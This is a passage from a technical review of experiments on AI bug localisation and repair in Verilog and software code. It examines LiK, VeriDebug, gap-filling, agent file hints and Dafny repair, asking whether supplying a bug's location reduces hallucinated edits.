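| Qwen3-8B | 14.25 | 11.97 | 13.2 | 13.0 |

Even if the error counts are accurate, fewer failed edits didn't reliably mean more repairs. With the new interface, GPT-5 had 88 percent fewer failed edits, but its solve rate rose by only 1.2 percentage points, presumably because it had usually recovered from failed edits with the text-based editor. GPT-5-nano had more failed edits with the new interface but solved twice as many tasks. The number of tasks it finished without producing any usable change fell from 233 with the text-based editor to 36.

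The editing tool is only part of the reason, because CODESTRUCT also lets the model read code by name. GPT-5-mini solved 60.6 percent of the tasks with the new reading tool and the old text-based editing, almost the same as with the original interface. Removing only the reading tool lowered its score to 56.8 percent.

### Copying by line number in Copy-as-Decode

Copy-as-Decode has the model write instructions for building the new file. One kind of instruction copies a range of lines from the original, and the other inserts new text. For the adder, the correct instructions amount to this:

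```
copy    lines 1-6
insert  assign total = a + b;
copy    lines 8-9
```

The software restricts which tokens the model can produce at each step, so the instructions always have a valid form. It then inserts the copied lines directly from the original, so the model never writes the copy itself, whereas ARSP used line positions to correct a faulty copy afterwards. The design is mainly meant to save time, because inserting a known passage is much faster than generating it token by token, but it also prevents the model from altering a line while copying it.

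The model can still choose the wrong lines. If the first instruction copies lines 1 to 7, the subtraction stays in the file and `total` has two assignments. If the last one copies only line 9, the comparison disappears. All these numbers exist in the file, so the software accepts them, and the result is the same kind of silent error as with line ranges. (The numbers always refer to the original file, which at least prevents one part of an edit from shifting the lines for the next.)

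To test how precise the copied line ranges must be, Liu took correct instructions for 482 edits and randomly moved the start and end of each range by at most one line. The share of exactly correct results fell from 100 percent to 15.5 percent.

Choosing the ranges was difficult for a small model. Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 385 examples and tested it on 33 Python bug fixes, running the experiment three times. The trained model reproduced the reference fix in 17 of 99 attempts, up from none of 33 before training. In 63 attempts, it got both the starts and the ends of ranges wrong. GPT-5-mini reached 80 percent with a version that only describes the format in the prompt, so the small model's low score may be due more to its size than to the format.

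In another 15 attempts, the trained model chose the right ranges but didn't reproduce the reference fix, often because it inserted different text. Some of these edits could be valid alternative fixes, since Liu compared the text and didn't run tests. The software places almost no restrictions on inserted text, so these edits could also contain undefined names.

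## Telling a model which Verilog line is buggy

A different edit format can prevent some misquotations, but it doesn't help the model find the bug. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2024), from the group that later developed ARSP, trained a model called LiK to name the buggy line of a Verilog module. They then added that line to the prompt of a second model, GPT-3.5, which had to write the fix. Their paper, *Location is Key*, appeared at the Design Automation Conference in 2025 and is an early controlled test of giving a model the bug's location in Verilog.

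### How LiK learned to locate bugs

LiK receives a description of what the circuit should do and the faulty code, and it outputs one line. It uses no tests or simulator. The researchers started from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, an open-weight coding model with 16 billion parameters, and trained it in four stages:

1. **Verilog and C.** The model learned from about 92,000 samples of code and technical text.
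2. **Worked examples.** The researchers put bugs into correct modules and told Claude 3.5 Sonnet which line was faulty. Claude wrote out reasoning that arrives at this line without mentioning it beforehand. The 7,622 usable examples became training text.
3. **Questions and answers.** The model saw 7,866 faulty modules, each with the text of the buggy line as the answer.
4. **Comparisons.** For each of 3,542 modules, the model saw the buggy line as the good answer and a correct line, usually one it had wrongly accused before, as the bad answer.

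The last stage uses a method called SimPO. It scores a line $y$ by its average log-probability per token, given the prompt $x$:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

If $y_w$ is the buggy line and $y_l$ the correct one, training maximises

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta s(y_w) - \beta s(y_l) - \gamma\big),$$

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The researchers set β to 2 and γ to 1, so the buggy line has to beat the correct one by a margin.

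This stage trains LiK not to call correct lines buggy, because the bad answer is a real line with nothing wrong with it. It includes no examples of lines that don't exist, so LiK learns to quote code accurately only from the question-and-answer stage, which requires the exact text of the buggy line.

The test set has 102 faulty versions of the designs in RTLLM, a collection of 29 circuits of 35 to 175 lines. Each version has one altered line and compiles but fails its testbench. The bugs are 25 wrong operators, 26 wrong numbers, 24 confused variable names, 13 wrong keywords and 14 wrong clock edges. The training bugs followed the same five patterns. The untrained model located fewer than 14 percent of the test bugs on its first attempt. LiK located 87.5 percent after the third stage and 93.4 percent after the fourth.

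### Closest-line scoring

Older locators often return a line number. LiK returns the text of the line because Yao and colleagues expected a language model to be less accurate with numbers, though they don't report testing this. LiK therefore has to copy a line from its prompt, and it can produce text that isn't in the source, just as a model writing a search/replace edit can.

To mark an answer, the researchers measure its edit distance from the lines of the module and treat the nearest line as LiK's choice. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. In the nine-line adder, where line 7 wrongly subtracts, the rule would mark these possible answers as follows:

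| Possible answer | Nearest real line | Edit distance | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assign total = a - b;` | 7 | 0 | Correct |
| `assign total = a - c;` | 7 | 1 | Correct |
| `assign total = a - b - carry_in;` | 7 | 11 | Correct |
| `assign less = (a <= b);` | 8 | 6 | Wrong |

The adder has no signal called `c` or `carry_in`, but both answers that use these names count as correct locations. The rule sets no maximum distance, so it matches every answer to some line. If the bug were in line 8, even the invented comparison in the last row would count as correct. An editor with a fuzzy-matching threshold of 0.8 would reject the `carry_in` answer, whose similarity to line 7 is 0.79. Bai and colleagues' FVDebug, which requires an exact quotation, would reject the `c` answer too.

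The rule is sensible for measuring location alone, because a programmer who reads `a - c` can tell which line it refers to, and software can recover the real line in the same way. But the 93.4 percent measures only how well LiK locates a line, so LiK could have misquoted every line it located and still received the same score.

The rule also complicates the comparison with other models. On the same bugs, GPT-4 scored 77.9 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90.8 percent. These models gave longer answers, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if the buggy line appeared anywhere in it. They acknowledge that this helps GPT-4 and Claude, which might mention the line without identifying it as buggy. However, the line apparently had to appear with its exact text, so GPT-4 could have been marked wrong for a copying error that would not have counted against LiK.

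### GPT-3.5 with and without the line

For the repair test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the circuit's description, the faulty module and the line LiK had flagged, and asked for the fixed code. The control prompt was the same but didn't identify the flagged line. A repair counted as successful if it had no syntax errors and passed the testbench.

| Prompt | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
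| Without LiK's line | 40.39 | 63.77 |
| With LiK's line | 58.92 | 80.89 |

If the researchers sampled 20 answers per bug, as they did when testing LiK, the pass@1 scores correspond to 824 and 1,202 successes in 2,040 attempts. The prompts differed only in whether they identified the buggy line, so that information very probably caused this large gain.

The value of a *correct* line is less certain, because LiK was sometimes wrong and the paper doesn't report those cases separately. If 6.6 percent of the supplied lines were wrong, GPT-3.5 succeeded in between 56 and 63 percent of attempts with a correct line. The lower figure applies if it always succeeded when given a wrong line, and the higher one if it never did. So at least 37 percent of attempts with a correct line failed. The researchers never supplied a wrong line on purpose, so we don't know whether GPT-3.5 would ignore it or damage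 a correct statement.

The paper doesn't count hallucinated edits either. GPT-3.5 wrote out the fixed code without having to quote the old code, so its answers can't be used to test whether telling it the buggy line makes it quote nonexistent code less often. The fixed code could still contain undefined names, some of which would compile as one-bit wires. There were 1,216 failures when the model wasn't told the buggy line and 838 when it was, and any share of them might have involved an undefined name.

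LiK's line could even have introduced such names. The paper doesn't specify whether GPT-3.5 received LiK's own text or the real line matched to it. If LiK outputs `assign total = a - b - carry_in;` and the software passes this on unchanged, the prompt presents `carry_in` as part of the program, and GPT-3.5 might correct the operator but keep the invented signal. Replacing LiK's text with the matched line would prevent this.

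The gain would probably have been smaller with a stronger repair model than GPT-3.5. On its own, GPT-3.5 could locate only 42.4 percent of the bugs, so LiK often supplied a location that GPT-3.5 couldn't have found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could locate about nine in ten, so LiK's answer would rarely have added anything. The researchers didn't repeat the repair test with Claude or GPT-4. The task was also simple because the designs were small and each bug was confined to one line, so LiK's answer covered everything that needed to change.

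### How a location can help without reducing inventions

Giving the location may make repairs succeed more often simply because the model stops editing the wrong line. This could be a large improvement, since patches that changed the wrong code were about four times as common in the Java study as patches with undefined names. In longer modules, the location could also counteract the dilution that Yao and colleagues describe in their ARSP work, where one faulty line is lost among hundreds of others.

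Giving the location also makes the fix easier to guess. A model told that `assign total = a - b;` is wrong can try the obvious fix, changing the minus to a plus, even if it hasn't inferred what the circuit should do. About a quarter of the bugs in the LiK test were wrong operators.

Giving the model the buggy line's location may also make it less likely to change the rest of the module. This would reduce over-editing and might prevent some accidental changes when the model rewrites the whole file. But the location wouldn't indicate which signals the model can use in the new line.

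Suppose, for example, that 200 of GPT-3.5's 2,040 attempts used an undefined name both with and without LiK's line, and that all 378 additional successes came from attempts that would otherwise have changed the wrong line. Undefined names would be as common as before, but their share of the failures would rise from 16 to 24 percent.

*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of AI agents in chip design, points out that reporting localisation and repair results separately helps show whether a gain comes from a smaller search or from better patches. Researchers would also have to count undefined names with and without the location in the prompt to find out whether giving it reduces them.

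### VeriDebug's claim about hallucination

*VeriDebug* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the LiK paper by presenting guidance about the bug as a remedy for hallucination. Its model has about seven billion parameters and learns to locate and correct bugs together.

VeriDebug converts the debugging request and each candidate line into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and ranks the lines by how similar their embeddings are to the request's. Because it chooses among existing lines, it can't misquote one at this step. The highest-ranked lines and likely bug types then go into a prompt, and the same model writes out the buggy code and its correction, so it can misquote the program at this later step.

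The training objective for locating bugs compares each request $q_i$ with the correct line $d_i$ and with other lines in the same batch of $M$ examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(\tau\,\text{sim}(q_i,d_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(\tau\,\text{sim}(q_i,d_j))}.$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and τ controls how sharply the objective separates them. Training lowers this loss by moving the request closer to the buggy line than to the others. The researchers add it, with equal weight, to the usual loss for predicting the correction's text. The training prompts mix the true buggy line with randomly chosen ones, which may train the model not to rely on every suggested location.

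GPT-4 created the data by inserting about 8,000 bugs into working modules, and the researchers set aside a tenth of the bugs for testing. The table gives the percentage of bugs for which the model's first answer was right.

| What the model learned | Location | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes only | 39.5 | 36.6 |
| Fixes and locations | 66.5 | 60.6 |
| Fixes, locations and bug types | 67.2 | 64.7 |

(The text of the paper also gives the last figure as 64.2.) A fix counts only if the new line exactly matches the reference. If the reference is `a + b`, the equivalent `b + a` is marked wrong. The LiK study judged repairs by running tests, so VeriDebug's 64.7 percent isn't evidence that it beats GPT-3.5's 58.92. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) make the same point about comparing results with different definitions of success in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*.

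Learning to locate bugs raised the fix rate by 24 percentage points, but this doesn't isolate the effect of supplying a location, because the two versions differ in their training as well as in the information they use to write a fix. In every version tested, the fix rate was about two to six points below the location rate. This suggests that finding the line was the main difficulty, although part of the connection comes from scoring fixes by exact match, since a correction to the wrong line will rarely match the reference.

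The only evidence about hallucination is one example. In a module called `BaudRate12C`, the buggy line is `Clock12C <= Clock12C;`. The version trained only on fixes misquoted it as `Clock12C <= !Clock12C;`, which isn't in the module. The version that also learned locations quoted the line correctly.

This is a clear case of missing source text. The exclamation mark means "not", and a clock signal has to keep switching between 0 and 1, so the invented line is probably what the program should have contained. The model may have reproduced familiar, correct code instead of quoting the faulty code. The two lines differ by one character, so LiK's scoring would have accepted the invented one as a correct location.

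Wang, Yao and colleagues conclude that location-aware debugging prevents hallucinations, but they don't report how often either version misquoted the program. They could have counted this with a simple text search, checking whether the supposedly buggy code in each output appears in the corresponding module, for all of the about 800 test modules. The fix rate can't replace that count because it depends only on the corrected line, so an answer could quote invented code and still count as a success if its correction was right.

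The fix rate sets an upper limit on how often answers used undefined names, since a line that matches the reference shouldn't contain any. That limit is 35.3 percent of answers for the full model and 63.4 percent for the version trained only on fixes. The actual rates could be close to zero for both.

Part of the problem is that the paper's introduction describes hallucination as "plausible but incorrect code". By that definition, more correct fixes almost automatically mean fewer hallucinations, whether or not the model invents less code.

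The paper's comparison with GPT-4 also calls for caution. The paper reports that GPT-4 located 77.9 percent of the bugs on the first attempt and 93.9 percent within five attempts. The LiK paper gives the same two figures for GPT-4 on a different test set, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Newer models and larger designs

Nobody appears to have repeated the GPT-3.5 test with a 2025 or 2026 model while changing only the supplied line. The closest comparison is in *RTLDetective* (Javidnia, Zhang and Koushanfar, 2026), which used Qwen3-Coder-30B to repair 81 functional bugs in RTLLM designs. Its localiser uses simulation to identify suspicious signals and supplies the relevant clock cycles as well as the lines. With up to three rounds of repair, the system fixed 66.7 percent of the bugs with the localiser and 59.3 percent without it.

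These percentages correspond to 54 and 48 bugs. In a separate run with the localiser and the same three-round limit, the system fixed 58 bugs, so the six-bug difference could be partly due to chance. Both versions also received test results and a summary of the circuit's signals, which left less for the localiser to add. The study measured successful repairs and didn't count invented code.

*REFORGE* (Hossain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.5. The models delivered a checked repair in 32 of 63 runs when given only the source code and a request to fix it, and in 45 when the prompt also contained a ranking of suspicious regions, a record of the failure and information about the design's structure. Newer models can evidently still benefit from guidance, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the location from that of the other information.

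Across all their experiments, 3.9 times more repairs passed the testbench than passed all the applicable checks. Some of those checks concern security, so the ratio doesn't carry over to the LiK study. But GPT-3.5's repairs only had to pass a testbench, so some may have passed and still been wrong.

LiK did badly on a larger design. In *Debug Like a Human*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested it on Ibex, a processor core with about 19,000 lines of SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. They inserted 119 bugs and gave LiK the module containing each one. LiK located seven, or about 6 percent, even though finding the right block of code counted as a success. The researchers attribute this to the length of the modules, which seems likely because the examples used to train LiK to locate bugs were at most 2,600 tokens long.

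If an engineer used LiK to guide repairs to Ibex, most of the supplied lines would be wrong. We can't use the GPT-3.5 experiment to predict what would happen, because the lines supplied in it were nearly always right.

Stronger systems still have trouble finding bugs. In *HWE-Bench* (2026), the best coding agent resolved 70.7 percent of 417 real hardware bugs, and failure to locate the fault was one of three recurring causes of failed repairs. But an agent that can search the code and run tests may gain little from even a perfect location. For software bugs, *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) reports gains of only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points from providing the correct files or symbols.

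Knowing the bug's location also helps less when the bug is a missing feature. *VeriPilot* (2026), which examines 16 hardware bugs that GPT-4o couldn't repair alone, notes that the main difficulty in such cases is writing a lot of new code. Writing more new code gives the model more chances to use an undefined name.

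## Right and wrong bug locations in software repair

No published study in any programming language appears to have counted hallucinated edits both with and without the bug's location supplied. The test of GPT-3.5 with LiK's buggy lines measured only successful repairs. Cai and colleagues counted undefined names, but they gave every model the functions to change. Most experiments on software bugs also measure only whether the repaired program passes its tests. A study from September 2026 comes closer because it records how often the edited program is still valid Python.

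### Filling a gap where the suspect code was

The study uses a form of repair in which the model has nothing to misquote. Software removes the suspicious code, gives the model the text before and after the gap, and inserts whatever the model writes. For the adder, whose line 7 subtracts when it should add, the model would receive this:

```
  output       equal
);
  (gap)
  assign equal = (a == b);
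endmodule
```

The right answer is `assign total = a + b;`. The edit can't quote source text that isn't in the file, because the software has already selected what to replace, and the model can't damage the rest of the file by miscopying it. But the model can still write `a + b + carry_in`, which fits the gap just as well. It also isn't shown the faulty line, so it may write the same line again. If the software removes line 8 instead, the best the model can do is restore the comparison, because the bug is outside the gap.

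In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) compared three ways of retrying a Python program that had failed its tests. The model filled a gap at the most suspicious lines, filled a gap of the same length at a random place, or ignored the failed program and wrote a new one from the problem description. The random gap is a control. If small edits succeed simply because they are small, filling the random gap should work as well as filling the suspicious one.

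To find suspicious lines, Jha used a standard formula called Ochiai, which scores each line $\ell$ by the tests that run it:

$$s(\ell) = \frac{n_f(\ell)}{\sqrt{N_f\,[n_f(\ell) + n_p(\ell)]}}.$$

$N_f$ is the total number of failing tests, and $n_f$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. If two tests fail and both run a line that no passing test runs, the line scores 1. If two passing tests also run it, the score falls to 2/√8, or about 0.71. The software removed all the lines tied for the highest score, usually only one.

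Three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters produced 488 failing programs. The tests a user would normally have gave a usable bug location for only 44 of them, mainly because 212 of the programs passed every visible test. Adding hidden tests raised that number to 177. For each of these programs, the model made 16 attempts with each method.

| Method | Passed all tests (%) | Same program as before (%) | Not valid Python (%) |
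|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 10.1 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Gap at suspicious lines | 4.3 | 48.9 | 2.5 |
| Gap at random lines | 1.1 | 41.4 | 2.5 |

The last column comes closest to counting invented code at right and wrong locations, but it isn't a direct count, because an undefined name is valid syntax and a syntax error needn't involve invented code. The two gap methods had the same error rate, which suggests that the errors came from the format and not the location. Jha traced many of them to models that kept writing past the end of the gap. Before a correction to the software, this spoiled 13.4 percent of the attempts at suspicious lines. Models with four billion parameters or fewer could hardly use the format, and 65.5 percent of their filled-in programs were invalid.

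Filling the gap at the suspicious lines worked better than filling the random gap, although the difference wasn't statistically reliable for any single model. Writing a new program worked more than twice as often as either. The difference between the methods was even larger for a fourth model, Mistral-Small-24B, which succeeded 11.9 percent of the time when writing new programs and 0.6 percent when filling in the suspicious lines. Only Gemma showed no clear difference between the methods.

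The middle column helps explain why gap-filling did so badly. In almost half of the attempts at suspicious lines, the model wrote back exactly what the software had removed. The same model had written the surrounding code, so the faulty line was often the most likely text given the lines around it. Widening the gap to about five lines reduced these exact repeats to under 5 percent, but new programs still succeeded more often.

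Gap-filling generated 22 tokens per attempt, compared with 371 for writing a new program. But 16 attempts at filling in the suspicious lines solved only 6.8 percent of the problems, fewer than one attempt at a new program. This comparison applies only to short programs that a model can write from scratch. Nobody would regenerate a large project to fix one bug, so the choice there is between an agent that searches for the bug and one that starts with a location.

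### File hints for coding agents

Al Awad and Ivanov made this comparison in their Loc2Repair experiment of June 2026. They ran three models in the same simple agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects. The prompt either gave no location, listed files predicted by one of two small models, or listed the files that the developers had changed. The agent could still read and edit any file. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved.

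| Repair model | No location | Files predicted by Qwen4B | Files predicted by Gemma4E4B | Correct files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 43.2 | 47.8 | 45.2 | 49.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.4 | 41.2 | 43.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.4 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| All three | 44.7 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 52.4 |

The predicted lists helped every model, even though only about half of them exactly matched the developers' files. The correct lists helped more. Across the three models, 230 attempts succeeded only with the correct files, but 114 succeeded only without a location. Each model tried each issue once per condition, so many of these differences, in both directions, are probably due to chance. The overall gain of 7.7 points is too large to be due to chance.

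Part of the gain may have come from saving time. A run that produced no valid patch within 30 minutes counted as a failure, and giving the agent the correct files shortened the average run by about two and a half minutes. An agent that takes less time to search can finish more repairs without getting better at writing them. Al Awad and Ivanov suggest that this may have happened with GLM-4.7 on harder issues.

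In October, *From Finding to Fixing* reported a much less favourable result for predicted locations. It used the same kind of agent and the same 500 Python issues, as well as 854 Java bugs from Defects4J. With three localisation methods and three models on each set, it made 18 comparisons. Success fell in 17 of them, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and rose by 0.4 points in the other. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the predictions probably had little effect. Giving the models the correct files hardly helped either, raising GPT-5.6 Luna's success on the Python issues from 73.4 to 74.2 percent.

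Stronger models can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite resolved about 58 percent of the Python issues without a location, not far above Qwen3.5 in the June experiment, and predicted locations added at most 0.4 percentage points. The limits on each run also differed. The October study capped the agent's cost and number of steps but didn't impose a 30-minute deadline, so saving time may have mattered less.

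The October agents also had little trouble finding the right file. In 89 to 99 percent of runs without a hint, they opened at least one file that the developers had changed. A hint mostly helped them find the file sooner. When the researchers rewrote the issue reports to remove clues about the location, the gain from giving the agents the correct files rose from 0.8 to 4.0 points. This fits the large gain in the LiK experiment, where GPT-3.5 often couldn't find the bug on its own.

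An explanation of the bug's cause raised Luna's success on the original Python issues to 77.8 percent, more than the 76.2 percent it reached when given the correct functions and classes. Giving it both raised success to 80.0 percent. However, the explanations were written by another run of Luna that had access to the developers' fix. It was told not to mention locations or the fix, but a good description of a cause can still make the fix obvious.

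### An early test with Codex

A much older model also benefited little from being given locations. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, tested a version of OpenAI's Codex that could edit existing programs. They gave it incorrect Java solutions to exercises from the programming site LeetCode, all written by Codex. It repaired 15 solutions when given the instruction "Fix bug in the program", 11 when given a suspicious line number, and 16 when given the text of the suspicious statement.

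The researchers used a statistical method to rank the statements in each program, then made five attempts at each of the ten most suspicious ones. If a program had only one faulty statement, at least nine of those ten locations were wrong. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of spreading attempts over a list of guesses than about the effect of knowing where the bug is.

In half of the 16 repairs, Codex changed code beyond the statement it was given. In one, the instruction named the start of a loop, and Codex moved a size check from inside the loop to a point before it. A tool that let the model replace only the named statement would have prevented that repair.

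Giving the model the statement's text may have worked better than giving its line number because the model could match the text to the program without counting lines. But the difference was only five repairs, from one model that no longer exists.

Fan and colleagues counted undefined names in Codex's original solutions but not in its repairs. Of 335 incorrect solutions, 13 failed to compile because they used undefined variables, functions or classes, and the researchers left these out of the repair test. Counting the same error in the edited programs would have shown whether any of the three instructions led Codex to invent fewer names.

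### Marking the wrong line on purpose

Some models may repair a known bug from memory. In *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, Camporese and Massacci (2025) propose an experiment to measure how much memory contributes to repairs of Java security vulnerabilities. The developers' fixes for these vulnerabilities are public, so models may have seen them in training. Recall could be especially easy when a model is asked to fill a gap at the bug's exact location, because the prompt contains the same surrounding code as the published fix.

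They plan to deliberately mark a line two, four or eight lines above or below the buggy one. They argue that a model relying on the mark should usually fail when it moves, while a model reproducing a memorized fix should do about equally well wherever the mark is. They would also test programs altered by renaming variables or changing the structure, for which no published fix exists.

The paper describes the method but gives no overall results, only an example with GPT-3.5. In a nine-line function that converts a list of objects to numbers, line 6 is vulnerable because it assumes that every object is a number. When the prompt marked line 2, which contains only an opening bracket, GPT-3.5 still wrote the developers' fix. When the prompt marked line 8, `return retval;`, the model reported that the function exposed an internal array and wrote a wrong patch. The model cited a real line and variable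 but invented the fault, since the function had just created the array and returning it exposed nothing.

Camporese and Massacci take the model's success when the bracket was marked as a sign of memorisation. But the model can read all nine lines, and a competent programmer would also ignore the mark because a bracket is obviously not a security fault. Repairing a bug despite a wrong location is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. It would be better to test wrong marks on the altered programs too. If the model could ignore them only in the original versions, memorisation would be the more likely explanation.

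*PATCHEVAL* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 230 vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go. Every prompt contained the vulnerable function and a description of the vulnerability. The models had one attempt each, and a repair had to pass both a security test and the project's ordinary tests. The table shows the number of successful repairs.

| Line marked in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
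|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 52 | 44 | 46.3 |
| Correct line | 50 | 62 | 51 | 54.3 |
| Random line within five lines | 41 | 51 | 49 | 47.0 |
| Random line further away | 36 | 49 | 43 | 42.7 |

Marking the correct line added eight repairs on average. Marking a nearby line made little difference, and marking a more distant one reduced repairs by nearly four. If the models had only reproduced memorized fixes, the four rows should have been about the same. But the differences are small for single attempts, and memorization could still explain some of the repairs in every row.

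Even when the marked line was far from the bug, the models made only 8 percent fewer repairs than they did with no mark. The description of the vulnerability probably helped, since the models could use it to look elsewhere in the function.

*PATCHEVAL* doesn't report undefined names for each row either, but it shows one patch in which SWE-agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, used an undefined variable even though it had received the vulnerable function. This agrees with the Java results from Defects4J, where models also invented names inside correctly supplied functions.

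### What happens when an agent follows a wrong location

A wrong location can lead a model to treat correct code as faulty, as GPT-3.5 did with the `return` statement. Its edit may then break working code and leave the real bug in place. An agent may notice the mistake because it can read other files and run tests.

*From Finding to Fixing* examined the runs in which every suggested file was wrong. The agent began with one of those files in 35 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model and the localisation method. Among the runs that began this way, GPT-5.6 Luna later reached a correct file in 67 to 91 percent, DeepSeek-v4 Flash in 57 to 96 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 35 to 67 percent.

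Reaching the correct file doesn't guarantee a repair. For 106 of the Python issues, a method called OrcaLoca gave Luna no correct location. Luna resolved 60.4 percent of these issues without any suggestions and 48.1 percent with OrcaLoca's. The drop was unusually large, and in a few other groups with wrong locations, the success rate didn't fall at all.

The researchers also read 40 runs in which the agent was given a wrong location. In 23 of them, the agent kept its main edit in the suggested code, and 9 of those patches passed the tests. In the other 17, it made its main edit elsewhere, and 13 passed. Patches were thus more likely to pass when the agent abandoned the wrong location, although the bugs in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

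"Wrong" here means different from the developers' fix, so a patch can still pass, as nine did. When a model fixed the same bug in at least two conditions, the successful patches changed different lines in 39 percent of the Python cases and 45 percent of the Java ones. Some bugs have no faulty line to mark. The developers fixed 20 percent of the Python issues and 29 percent of the Java bugs by only adding lines.

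Suggested bug locations are often wrong. In *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025), an automated tool ranked the true location among its top three for only 28 of 100 Java bugs. The repair rate was much lower with the tool's predictions than with the true locations.

### Repairing only the marked line in Dafny

Like the programs in the Eiffel study, programs in the language Dafny include a specification, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. In *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs*, Wu, Mendes and Abreu (2025) built a repair tool for Dafny programs with a single arithmetic bug. The tool located 89.7 percent of the bugs, and GPT-4o mini, the best of the four models, repaired 74.18 percent. The results are good for a small model, though the bugs were simple and the verifier rejected bad attempts.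 Because of how the tool works, they don't show whether marking the suspicious lines helped.

In one of their examples, a method should return the absolute value of `x`, but for negative numbers it returns `x*1` instead of `-x`. The tool works out what is true after each statement and has the verifier check whether the specification follows. For the negative case it doesn't, so the tool marks that `return` statement, adds the comment `//buggy line`, and asks the model for a corrected version of that line alone. The tool then inserts the answer and runs the verifier again. If the proof fails, the model gets up to two more attempts before the tool moves on to the next suspicious line.

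The model therefore never selects which line to change. Every successful repair changes a marked line, whether or not the comment affects the model's output. To measure the effect of marking, the researchers would have to give the same model the same programs without the comment, let it edit any line, and compare how many it repaired. They could also mark a random line, as Jha did with the placebo gap, but the study includes neither comparison.

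The format prevents edits that quote text missing from the source, because the model returns a new line without quoting the old one. Unlike in gap-filling, the faulty line stays in the prompt, so the model can see what it has to correct. The model could still use an undefined name, but Dafny would reject the program and the edit would count as a failed attempt. Readers couldn't tell from the repair rate why it had failed.

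### Wrong fixes in the right place

A model given the correct location still has to write the fix. In the Loc2Repair experiment, the three models failed on 196 to 267 of the 500 issues when they had the correct files. More precise locations don't remove the problem either. *RGFL* (2026) reran the repair step on 175 failed repairs in which the system had chosen the wrong lines, this time supplying the correct ones, and only 33 succeeded. Correcting the choice of functions or classes fixed 29 of 111 failed repairs.

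In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined where coding agents made their edits when they failed. They compared the edits of five fairly capable models, including GPT-5, with the developers' fixes on SWE-bench Verified. When these models ran in SWE-agent or OpenHands, they edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch in 60 to 69 percent of their failures.

"The right functions" is slightly generous, because an agent had to edit only half of the functions that the developers had changed for its attempt to count. The researchers sorted 914 of these failures from SWE-agent and put 161 in a category called "wrong function in file", so at least some of the failures in the headline figure still involved a wrong location.

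The pattern was also weaker outside Python. On PolyBench Verified, which includes Java, JavaScript and TypeScript projects, the same models had edited the right functions in only 21 to 33 percent of their failures in SWE-agent. More often, they hadn't opened the right files or read the right functions. Giving them the bug's location might help more there, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

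Their classification of the 914 failures doesn't count undefined names. The closest category, "wrong API call" (37 cases), doesn't separate calls to functions that don't exist from incorrect calls to real ones.

The largest group, which gives the paper its title, is 363 failures in which the agent reached the right code but didn't keep its progress. In 266 of them, it edited the right file at least three times, but the final patch contained none of those edits. In the other 97, it wrote something close to the developers' fix and later overwrote or damaged it.

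Five agents wrote exactly the developers' fix and then changed it. When Kim and colleagues restored the earlier versions, all five passed the tests. These agents already had the correct location and code, so telling them where the bug was could not have helped. Software that saved each version could recover such a fix, but it would need some way to recognise it. Kim and colleagues could identify the five because they had the developers' fixes for comparison.

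## Assertions, signal traces and reference designs as guides to hardware bugs

Hardware engineers seldom know which line is buggy when they start debugging. They usually have evidence of a failure, such as a failed assertion or a record of signal values, and trace it back to the cause. A model's prompt can include the same evidence, which can help narrow down the bug's location and, unlike a line number, can also show what the circuit should have done.

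### An inverted condition in a RISC-V processor

In October 2026, Das, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, tested this with GPT-5.5 on BRISC-V, an open-source design for processors that use the RISC-V instruction set. They inserted bugs into six modules that manage the processor's caches. Each repair had up to two stages:

1. GPT-5.5 received a block of code, usually 200 to 300 lines long, and a request to find the bug.
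2. If the design still failed, GPT-5.5 received the failed assertions in the same conversation and tried again.

After each stage, the researchers ran JasperGold, a model checker that tries to prove that each assertion holds for every possible sequence of inputs, not just the selected inputs a testbench tries. Such a proof can still miss bugs that the assertions don't check for. By JasperGold's measure, the assertions covered 89 to 98 percent of each module.

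The paper's main example is a bug in the snooper, a module that watches what the other processor cores do. Each core keeps copies of recently used data in its cache. When another core announces that it will overwrite some data, the snooper checks whether its own core has a copy. If so, the signal `hit` is 1 and the snooper has to mark the copy as invalid. The researchers changed one condition:

```
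correct   if (hit) begin
buggy     if (!hit) begin
```

When given only the code, GPT-5.5 missed the inversion. It reported a possible dead end or endless loop in another state, `WAIT_FOR_RESP`, and gave a few lines of code for that state. Das and colleagues call this reply a hallucination. It is best described as a false bug, because the state exists and the original module satisfied all 56 of its assertions. There is no sign that the reply quoted code that isn't in the module, but the paper doesn't print the original lines for comparison.

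The second prompt included this assertion, slightly shortened:

```
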